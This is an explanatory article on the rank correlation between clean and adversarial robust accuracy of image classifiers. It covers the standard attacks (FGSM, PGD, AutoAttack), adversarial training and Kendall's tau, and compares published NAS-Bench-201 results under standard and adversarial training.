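# Rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy across models

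## The two accuracies, the attacks, and what Kendall's coefficient counts

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its *clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test pictures it labels correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each picture slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice. Ranking a set of classifiers by each accuracy gives two rankings. Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ, measures how closely they agree, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to +1 if they are identical.

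Clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set, while a thorough attack can take thousands. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, ran four attacks on 6,466 small image networks so that other researchers could look up the results. If the clean ranking predicted the robust one, researchers could skip much of this computation. On real models, though, τ depends heavily on the attack and tends to fall as the allowed perturbation grows, so a value of τ is hard to interpret without knowing the attack.

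### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the threat model

CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories that much of this research uses, has a test set of 10,000 pictures. Suppose a model labels 9,400 of them correctly, so that its clean accuracy is 94%. An attacker then finds slight changes to 2,400 of those 9,400 that make the model err. The model still labels 7,000 of the 10,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 70%. The 600 pictures it got wrong without an attack count as errors in both accuracies, because the attacker is free to leave a picture unchanged. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. Dividing robust by clean accuracy gives *relative robustness*, here 74%, which is the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

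The *threat model* fixes what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attacker's options as a set:

$$\{z \in [0,1]^d : d(x,z) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The attacker may use any image z whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the *perturbation size*. The usual distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. The other common choice, ℓ2, is the straight-line length of the whole change, which lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Since an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, researchers write ℓ∞ sizes in 255ths. At ε = 8/255, all 3,072 red, green and blue values of a CIFAR-10 image may change at once, each by up to eight steps, or about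 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of pictures that the model labels correctly under *every* allowed change, which is a stricter standard than the example above suggests. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures on which it fails. An attack can miss a damaging change, so the count is an upper bound on the true figure, and a poor attack overstates robust accuracy. Certification methods,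 which prove that no allowed change can alter the label, give a lower bound that is often far below the true figure. Most published comparisons rely on attacks, and a robust accuracy is incomplete without the name of the attack and its ε.

### Five attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It works on the loss L, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and high when it does not. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed

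$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If a score is the sum of the inputs times their weights w, a change η to the picture shifts the score by w·η. The most damaging change within the limit ε is ε·sign(w), which shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed, because thousands of individually negligible changes all push the score the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack made one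 network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

FGSM was designed to be fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was never meant to be optimal. The gradient at x describes how the loss changes only near x. If the loss curves within the permitted region, one full-length step can end at an image the model classifies correctly, even though the region contains another image that the model would misclassify.

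Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker starts from the original picture or a random point within ε of it, computes the gradient there, and moves each value by a small step α. Π then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps. FGSM is the special case of one step of length ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better.

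Two papers that report "PGD accuracy" may have used somewhat different attacks. The usual version pushes the picture away from the correct label. Jung and colleagues replace the correct label with the one the model rates least likely and write the step with a minus sign, so their attack pulls the picture towards that label.

PGD also leaves the user to pick α, and a bad choice makes a model look sturdier than it is. Croce and Hein removed the choice with Auto-PGD (APGD). It starts with a large step, 2ε, and blends each new move with a quarter of the previous one so that the search keeps some momentum. At scheduled checkpoints (for 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, closer and closer together) it halves the step if either of two things has happened:

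- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best picture found so far, so it searches widely at first and locally later. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six hand-tuned versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

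Cross-entropy has a fault of its own. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and every gradient attack stalls. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces this without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

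$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here c is the model's raw score for the correct label, r is the highest score among the wrong labels, and h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels.

Square Attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, assume an attacker who can submit pictures and read off the model's score for each label. The attacker begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour value shifted by +ε or −ε at random. Each further round picks a square at a random position, resets its values to +ε or −ε (one sign per colour channel), and submits the result. The quantity to watch is the margin

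$$f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}),$$

the score of the correct label minus the best rival score. If the new square shrinks the margin, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops as soon as the margin turns negative, because the label is then wrong. This is a blunt procedure that needs thousands of queries per picture, but vanishing gradients do not hinder it.

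AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn, FAB (a gradient-based method that looks for the smallest change that flips the label), and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Each attack works only on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail, so the combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. For one network in Croce and Hein's tests, the four attacks run separately left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% accuracy, and together they left 29.4%. For all but one of 49 defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points.

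Differences of that size reorder models. In the same tests, one defended network from 2020 has 93.5% clean accuracy and keeps 89.5% under APGD on cross-entropy, while the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% and keeps 44.8%. The network with the higher clean accuracy therefore also looks more robust under that attack. Under AutoAttack, the first network drops to 0.0% and the second to 44.0%, which reverses their robustness order. The first attack had missed adversarial examples for the first network that AutoAttack found, so a correlation computed with a weak attack may reflect the attack as much as the models.

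### Standard and adversarial training

*Standard training* looks for the weights that make the average loss on unmodified pictures as small as possible. *Adversarial training*, in the formula of Mądry and colleagues, puts an attack inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For each small batch of pictures, the trainer attacks every picture using the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common recipe of seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Each update therefore takes roughly eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

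The first attempts to train on attacked pictures were impractical, because finding each altered picture required a computationally demanding optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by using FGSM, which takes little computation. They trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM pictures, which reduced a digit classifier's error on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Wu and colleagues note that models trained against a one-step attack such as FGSM remain vulnerable to more sophisticated attackers.

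Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The 98 tested against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of standardly trained networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the averages are 66.6% and 32.1%, and the gap is 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models whose designs match exactly. Bunzel took the standard figures from published sources instead of retraining the networks side by side, so these gaps partly reflect differences in training recipe.

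### Counting pairs

Maurice Kendall, a British statistician, introduced his coefficient in 1938. It needs only comparisons. Take two models from the collection. The pair is *concordant* if the model with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher robust accuracy, and *discordant* if it has the lower. A collection of n models contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. With P concordant and Q discordant ones,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

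*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a paper on medical statistics, describes this as the proportionate excess of concordant over discordant pairs among all pairs. If no two models tie on either accuracy, every pair is one or the other, so P + Q equals the total. Adding that equation to the definition of τ gives

$$\frac{P}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

When τ = 0.7, the model with higher clean accuracy also has higher robust accuracy in 85% of pairs. This falls to 50% of pairs at τ = 0 and 40% at τ = −0.2. Reading 0.7 as "right 70% of the time" therefore considerably underestimates the agreement.

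Five invented models show the counting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust, small ε | Robust, large ε | Robust, large ε, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 92 | 71 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 66 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 86 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 12 | 2 |

Five models make ten pairs. At small ε, only the pair A and B is discordant, because A is two points ahead on clean accuracy but one point behind on robust accuracy. The other nine pairs are concordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 is the fraction of concordant pairs. At large ε, each model has higher robust accuracy than every model above it in the table, so all ten pairs are discordant and τ = −1.

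Reading that −1 as a perfect trade-off calls for some caution, because even the most robust of the five models gets only 12% right under attack, about what guessing would give on a ten-category task. None of these models is useful against this attacker. τ depends only on how the models rank, not on their accuracy levels or the size of the gaps between them. A and B would still have counted as one discordant pair if B had led by thirty points instead of one.

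### Ties

In the last column of the table, A, B and C all have zero robust accuracy, a result that a strong attack can easily produce. The three pairs among them are tied, so they are neither concordant nor discordant. The other seven pairs are all discordant. Kendall's original formula, now called τ-a, still divides by all ten pairs and gives −7/10 = −0.7.

This is the lowest τ-a that five models with three tied pairs can have. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a linguistics paper, proves in its appendix that if a share s of all pairs is tied, τ-a must lie between s − 1 and 1 − s. Here s is 0.3, so the lowest possible value is −0.7. Ties pull τ-a towards zero even when the untied pairs are all concordant or all discordant, which is why *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data* (2018) warns that τ-a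 is likely to underestimate the correlation in data with many ties.

The usual correction is τ-b. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, defines it as

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}},$$

where T counts the pairs that tie only on the first measure and U those that tie only on the second. Pairs that tie on both drop out of the denominator. In the example P = 0, Q = 7, T = 0 and U = 3, so τ-b = −7/√(7 × 10), or about −0.84. Even this falls short of −1, because clean accuracy separates all five models and robust accuracy does not. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a relative of τ, divides by P + Q alone and does reach −1 here, at the price of disregarding the ties altogether.

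Ties also make it harder to interpret τ as a share of concordant pairs. For τ-a, (1 + τ)/2 still works as a share if each tied pair counts as half a success. For example, if no pairs are concordant and 30% are tied, τ-a is −0.7 and the share is 15%. τ-b has no easy interpretation in words, according to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*. SciPy and the Kendall option of R's standard correlation function both compute τ-b. The two versions nearly coincide when there are few ties, so the share is then a good approximation. If an attack has reduced the accuracy of a large proportion of the models to zero, readers also need the number of ties.

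### Spearman, Pearson and chance

Two other coefficients turn up in the same literature. Pearson's r measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line, and uses the accuracies themselves. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks, so a model five places out of position weighs more than one that is a single place out. All three run from −1 to +1, which invites comparison, and they give different values on the same data:

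| Coefficient with clean accuracy | Small ε | Large ε | Large ε, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| τ-b | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

For data with a joint normal distribution, Kendall's τ equals (2/π)·arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation, so an r of 0.7 corresponds to a τ of only 0.49. Accuracies bunch up near their ceilings and floors and are seldom normal, so the formula is only a rough guide. Jung and colleagues report Kendall's coefficient for their standardly trained networks, while Wu and colleagues report Spearman's, partly for the same networks, so a higher number in the second paper need not mean closer agreement.

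The last thing a reader needs is a sense of what chance can do. Suppose that the two rankings have nothing to do with each other. List the models by clean accuracy and add them one at a time: the i-th model is equally likely to be discordant with 0, 1, 2 or up to i − 1 of those already there. The variance of that count is (i² − 1)/12. Summing over all models gives the variance of Q, and rescaling from Q to τ gives a standard deviation of

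$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

If the two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of τ is about 0.25 for 10 models, so a τ of −0.3 across a ten-row results table is compatible with no relation. For five models it is 0.41, and 5 of the 120 possible orders, about 4%, give a τ of 0.8 or more. For the 6,466 networks of Jung and colleagues it is 0.008, so even a τ of 0.05 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

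The formula assumes no ties, and it describes scatter around zero, so it is not the error bar on a τ of 0.7. It also treats the models as independent draws, but many published models share a design, a training recipe or extra data, and ten variants of one network carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The accuracies themselves are also noisy. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, so two models a tenth of a point apart could easily swap places on a fresh test set. In a collection where most models are within a point of each other, many of the pairs that τ counts could swap this easily.

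## Every network in one design space, trained in two ways

Published models differ in design, training recipe and training data, so a rank correlation across them reflects all three. Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, avoid this problem by training thousands of networks with one recipe and varying only the wiring. Jung and colleagues attacked every design in one such collection after standard training, and Wu and colleagues later did the same after adversarial training. Under PGD at 8/255, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy was weak after standard training and almost perfect after adversarial training.

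### Two earlier samples

Before anyone had tested a complete collection of networks, two groups measured the relation between clean and robust accuracy on samples and got rather different answers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used a search program that proposed network designs for CIFAR-10 and received each design's FGSM accuracy at 8/255 as its reward. Each candidate trained for only ten epochs (passes over the training pictures) on 25,000 pictures, and a one-step attack altered half the pictures in every batch.

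Across 9,360 candidates, clean and FGSM accuracy were strongly correlated, although the paper gives no coefficient. The number of trainable weights predicted robustness much less well than clean accuracy did. Other researchers had reported that larger networks resist attacks better, and Cubuk and colleagues suggested that size had helped those networks because it also raised their clean accuracy.

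Despite the correlation, networks with high clean accuracy could differ considerably in robustness. Among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy spanned 22 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The range was more than eight standard deviations, so most of these networks had similar FGSM accuracy and a few were far from the rest. Two designs that the group later trained at full length both reached 95.1% clean accuracy after the same adversarial training, but one was more robust than the other.

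The 9,360 candidates are not a random sample, because the search program learned to propose designs that did well against FGSM. FGSM is also a weaker attack than PGD. A network that the group later trained against PGD kept 63.6% accuracy under FGSM and 50.1% under PGD. The paper has no matching scatter plot for PGD.

The second group, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), reported a much looser relation. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* gives a Kendall's τ of 0.324 between clean and FGSM accuracy and 0.282 between clean and PGD accuracy. The network with the higher clean accuracy was therefore also the more robust one in about 66% of pairs under FGSM and 64% under PGD. If the two rankings were unrelated, τ for 200 networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so chance does not explain this agreement.

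However, the group did not train those 200 networks individually. It adversarially trained one large network, called a supernet, which contains every candidate design as a part. It then drew the 200 designs at random and tested each with the weights it shares with the others, recalculating only the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. This saves a lot of computation, but the measured accuracies partly reflect how well the shared weights suit each design.

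Other results in the same paper suggest that weight sharing affects the correlation. For their final comparison on CIFAR-10, Ning and colleagues trained eight networks separately with the same adversarial recipe. Clean accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 85.7%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.0% to 53.6%. Of the 28 pairs of networks, two are tied on one accuracy or the other, and the other 26 are concordant. Eight is a small sample, and five of the networks came from a search that rewarded the average of clean and robust accuracy, which favours designs that are good at both. Still, a τ of 0.3 measured with shared weights is weak evidence about networks trained separately.

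### The cell

Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang released NAS-Bench-201 in 2020 so that researchers could compare architecture search methods on a fixed set of designs. All of its networks share an outer skeleton that repeats a small block, called the *cell*, and they differ only in the design of that block.

A cell has four nodes: an input, two intermediate nodes and an output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

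- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new value from a three-by-three patch using learned weights;
- a 1×1 convolution, which uses learned weights but looks at one position at a time;
- 3×3 average pooling, which takes the mean of a patch and has no weights;
- a skip, which passes its input on unchanged;
- zero, which removes the edge.

Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many compute the same thing. For example, if a skip joins the input to the first intermediate node, that node is a copy of the input, so an edge can start from either one with the same result. Removing such duplicates leaves 6,466 distinct designs.

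Jung and colleagues used trained weights that were already available. The networks had been trained in the standard way for 200 epochs, with random flips and crops of the images but no adversarial attacks. Each design was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet categories, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels), for a total of 19,398 networks.

The group attacked all the networks with FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, APGD with 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack with 5,000 search steps. The perturbation sizes were 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, in units of 1/255, with some further sizes for FGSM. The smallest lets an attacker change a colour value by at most a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

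### After standard training, the attack decides

Jung and colleagues used these results to compute Kendall's τ between every pair of rankings, including the ranking by clean accuracy, and published the values as a coloured grid. They interpret the grid as showing that rankings under the same attack at different sizes are more alike than rankings under different attacks. A design that ranks high against one attack may rank low against another.

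Wu and colleagues computed exact values of Spearman's ρ on the same CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the largest perturbation size. It is 0.891 between clean and FGSM accuracy and 0.322 between clean and PGD accuracy. The two attacks also agree rather poorly, at 0.487. The FGSM ranking is therefore much closer to the clean ranking than to the PGD ranking, even though both attacks are supposed to measure the same property at the same perturbation size.

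These are Spearman coefficients, which are usually higher than Kendall's. For jointly normal data, a Spearman coefficient ρ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 2·sin(πρ/6), which the arcsine formula converts to Kendall's τ. By this rough conversion, 0.891 becomes a τ of about 0.71, or 86% concordant pairs. The PGD figure of 0.322 becomes a τ of about 0.22, or 61% concordant pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

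Differences between attacks appear at small perturbation sizes too. At 1/255, designs that search programs chose for clean accuracy had around 64% accuracy under FGSM and 18% to 19% under APGD, while the best designs in the space had 69% and 54%. Choosing on clean accuracy therefore lowered robust accuracy by about five points under FGSM and about 35 under APGD, so testing only with FGSM would understate the loss.

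When the perturbation size ε is zero, the attacker can't change the image, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy and the two rankings are identical. At ε = 8/255 under PGD, most of that agreement is gone. Jung and colleagues describe a similar loss for another predictor, the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly a network's output scores react to tiny changes in the pixels. It correlates well with the robust rankings under FGSM, and under the other attacks when ε is small, but it no longer does at larger ε, especially under APGD.

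Perhaps the most awkward result for anyone hoping to predict robustness from a design is that the rankings often don't carry over between the three image datasets. The correlations between datasets are positive under FGSM but close to zero or even negative under the other three attacks. A design that ranks high under PGD on CIFAR-10 is thus no more likely than any other to rank high under PGD on CIFAR-100.

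One possible explanation is that robustness after standard training depends on the images as much as on the architecture. Another is that it varies between training runs. The data set has only one trained network for each architecture and image collection, so it cannot separate these explanations. The PGD ranking does contain some signal, since random numbers would not correlate at 0.487 with the FGSM ranking.

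Results for ordinary image corruption are similarly mixed. Jung and colleagues tested the CIFAR networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. The networks' rankings under different kinds were mostly uncorrelated. But accuracy averaged over all kinds and strengths rose fairly steadily with clean accuracy, more steadily than average accuracy under attack did. An average over many tests can thus track clean accuracy even when rankings on the individual tests differ.

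### Equal size, unequal robustness

Clean accuracy predicts robustness only loosely, so something else about a design must matter. Size matters to some extent, since Jung and colleagues found that networks with more weights in the cell are generally more robust. To hold the number of weights constant, they selected the 408 designs whose cells contain exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. The robust accuracy of these designs on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and perturbation sizes, ranges from 0.21 to 0.40, so wiring alone can nearly double it.

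Almost none of the 20 most robust designs has a convolution on the edge directly from the input to the output, or on the edge from the input to the second intermediate node. None removes or skips the first edge, from the input to the first intermediate node. Most place their two convolutions one after the other. The group hypothesizes that stacking convolutions improves robustness, and calls this a first observation.

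The 408 designs have equal numbers of weights, yet their average robust accuracy ranges from 0.21 to 0.40, so parameter count does not determine robustness. Their clean accuracies also differ, and part of the spread may simply separate good classifiers from poor ones. The average includes perturbation sizes below 1/255, where an attacker can do little and robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy, so it partly reflects clean accuracy, to a degree that depends on the sizes chosen. The range therefore does not measure how much robustness can vary between designs that classify equally well.

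A second analysis starts from the design with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and changes one operation at a time. There are up to 24 such changes, four alternatives for each of six edges. Some of them raise the average robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. This is not very surprising when the change adds weights, but replacing the 3×3 convolution between the two intermediate nodes with average pooling also makes the network more robust, even though it removes weights.

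This result doesn't establish that the wiring itself creates a trade-off, because no design in the collection has higher clean accuracy than the starting one. Every change must leave clean accuracy the same or lower it, so any change that improves robustness will look like a trade-off, even if the two accuracies are unrelated. Starting from randomly chosen designs would test the idea properly, and the data set contains everything needed for that.

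Under ordinary corruptions, by contrast, every one-operation change to this design lowered both accuracies. The design with the highest average accuracy on corrupted images differs from this one by two changes. It drops one 3×3 convolution and replaces a 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 one.

### The same designs after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained all 6,466 designs again, this time adversarially, on the same three image datasets, with three random starting points per design on each dataset. Training these roughly 58,000 networks for 50 epochs each took about 107,000 GPU hours. The group then measured accuracy under FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

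The paper's correlation table covers FGSM and PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Spearman coefficients are below, alongside the values for the standardly trained networks.

| Rankings compared | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and FGSM accuracy | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean and PGD accuracy | 0.322 | 0.985 |
| FGSM and PGD accuracy | 0.487 | 0.998 |

After adversarial training, the designs rank in nearly the same order by clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy. A ρ of 0.985 converts to a τ of roughly 0.89, so the design with the higher clean accuracy is also the more robust one in about 95% of pairs. FGSM would rank these designs almost as well as PGD, with a small fraction of the computation.

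The two data sets also share their designs, so one can ask how well a measurement on the standardly trained version of a design predicts the adversarially trained version. Wu and colleagues give the Spearman coefficients for that too:

| Measured after standard training | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | FGSM accuracy after adversarial training | PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
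|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.898 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.382 |

Among standardly trained networks, clean accuracy predicts well which designs will best withstand PGD after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.970. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is by far the worst of the three predictors, at 0.382. An engineer who has only standardly trained copies to examine would therefore do better to compare their clean accuracy than to attack them with PGD.

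Part of the reason may be that networks have little robustness to rank after standard training. The best design after standard training reaches about 30% accuracy, averaged over FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and the best after adversarial training reaches about 60%. The ten most robust designs also look noticeably different under the two kinds of training. After adversarial training, 3×3 convolutions fill most of their edges and a skip connection runs from input to output.

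The rise from 0.322 to 0.985 is only partly due to adversarial training, because the two measurements differ in other ways. One recipe trained for 200 epochs and the other for 50. The measurements also used different versions of PGD, and Jung and colleagues' version pushed each image towards the label the network rated least likely. Cubuk and colleagues had found that the choice of target matters. For small ε, the accuracy lost to FGSM or PGD grew roughly in proportion to ε (exponents between 0.9 and 1.3), while the accuracy lost to a one-step attack towards the least likely label grew roughly as ε² (exponents between 1.8 and 2.5).

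The FGSM comparison, from 0.891 to 0.989, does not have this second problem, and its gap is in the same direction but much smaller. It is unknown how much of the PGD gap would remain under one common version of the attack, but anyone with both sets of weights could measure it.

Wu and colleagues ranked the designs by average robust accuracy on each of the three image datasets and found that the rankings were highly correlated. Standardly trained networks had shown no such correlation under iterative attacks. The group concludes that researchers could search for a robust design on a small dataset and use it on a larger one. These results are also less subject to chance than the earlier data because they come from three training runs per design instead of one.

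Accuracy under corruption also correlates with PGD accuracy at 3/255. At the highest corruption strength, the coefficient is at least 0.916 for 14 of the 15 corruption types, but −0.555 for reduced contrast. The group notes that the networks are no longer robust to fog or contrast changes at this strength, so the negative coefficient comes from ranking networks that have largely failed the test.

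### Past the training limit

After adversarial training, agreement is high at the attack sizes that Wu and colleagues correlated, none of which exceeds the 8/255 used in training. A small table in their appendix covers larger attacks. To check that PGD was not overstating robustness, they grouped the designs by how many of their six edges are zero and attacked the most robust design from each of the five groups at sizes up to 255/255. The figures below are percentages on CIFAR-10, except for the last row, which gives τ-a against clean accuracy, calculated from those percentages.

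| Zero edges | Clean | PGD 3/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 | PGD 32/255 | PGD 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46 | 69.24 | 48.26 | 17.74 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 79.28 | 68.74 | 47.98 | 17.44 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 78.42 | 67.79 | 47.11 | 17.39 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 74.56 | 64.72 | 44.42 | 15.99 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 53.20 | 45.28 | 31.91 | 13.93 | 1.93 | 0.10 |
| τ-a | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

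For perturbations up to 16/255, twice the training limit, the five networks rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by clean accuracy. At 32/255 the order changes, and the network with by far the lowest clean accuracy has the highest robust accuracy.

This reversal has little practical meaning. At 32/255, all five networks are far below the 10% accuracy that guessing would give, and the first four are within 0.06 points of each other, which is six pictures out of 10,000. The fifth leads by more, about 110 pictures, but this may not be real robustness. At 3/255, it is the only one of the five that Square Attack damaged more than PGD did, leaving 44.27% accuracy where PGD left 45.28%. A black-box attack should not beat one that can use the gradients, so PGD probably misses some damaging changes on this network.

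Even so, the table shows that averages over many values of ε can mislead. The same five networks, with the same weights and attack, give a τ of 1 or −0.4 depending only on ε.

### Disagreement among the best designs

With a correlation of 0.985, clean and robust accuracy put most pairs of designs in the same order. But 6,466 designs make about 20.9 million pairs, so if 5% are ordered differently, that is still about a million pairs. When Wu and colleagues plotted the two rankings against each other, the rankings agreed well among the poorer designs and diverged among the better ones.

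The main reason is that large accuracy differences between networks produce most of the correlation across the whole collection. In the table above, the network with four zero edges trails the others by more than 20 points of clean accuracy, and no plausible difference in wiring could make up for that at 8/255. A collection with many such designs therefore has many pairs that clean and robust accuracy rank in the same order. The best designs are too close in accuracy to provide such pairs.

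A calculation with idealised data shows the size of this effect. If two bell-shaped measures have a correlation of 0.985 overall, the correlation is about 0.92 within the top tenth on the first measure and about 0.87 within the top hundredth. It falls because the values vary less within those groups, even though the underlying relation is the same.

Wu and colleagues found that the distribution of clean accuracy has a sharp peak, much sharper than for FGSM or PGD accuracy. Many designs therefore have almost the same clean accuracy but differ more in robust accuracy, so their ranking by clean accuracy depends on very small differences.

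An accuracy of 79% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.4 points, and one of 48% has a standard error of 0.5. The design with the best average robust accuracy has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD at 8/255, while one search on clean accuracy alone ended with averages of 79.6% and 47.8%. Neither difference is larger than the standard error of a single measurement. Repeating the training three times reduces the variation from random initialization but not the error from the choice of test images.

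Chance probably does not explain all of the disagreement at the top, because designs can also differ in robustness for reasons that do not affect clean accuracy. The full-length results of Cubuk and colleagues point in that direction, since they show unequal robustness at equal clean accuracy. A fairly easy check would be to rank the best designs under PGD in each of the three training runs and on different halves of the test set. If the order stays the same, it reflects the designs rather than noise.

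The separately trained networks of Ning and colleagues show the same thing on a small scale. They report seven adversarially trained networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with clean accuracies from 92.3% to 95.0%. Under 20-step PGD, 15 of the 20 untied pairs are concordant. All five discordant pairs are among the four networks with the highest clean accuracy, which are within 0.8 points of each other. τ-a is 0.48 across all seven networks and −0.67 across the top four. Four networks are far too few to establish a negative relation, but someone choosing among them by clean accuracy would have picked the network at 95.0%, which has 57.0% accuracy under attack, over the one at 94.5%, which has 61.6%.

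### What the complete set leaves open

Testing all 6,466 designs avoids the selection bias found in published models. Authors publish models that did well on something, so a correlation among those models partly reflects what the authors were trying to improve. Testing every design also eliminates sampling error from the choice of designs, so the coefficients describe the whole population for this collection and these training runs. Each regime used one recipe throughout, so differences between networks within a regime come from the wiring or from chance in training, not from data or training effort.

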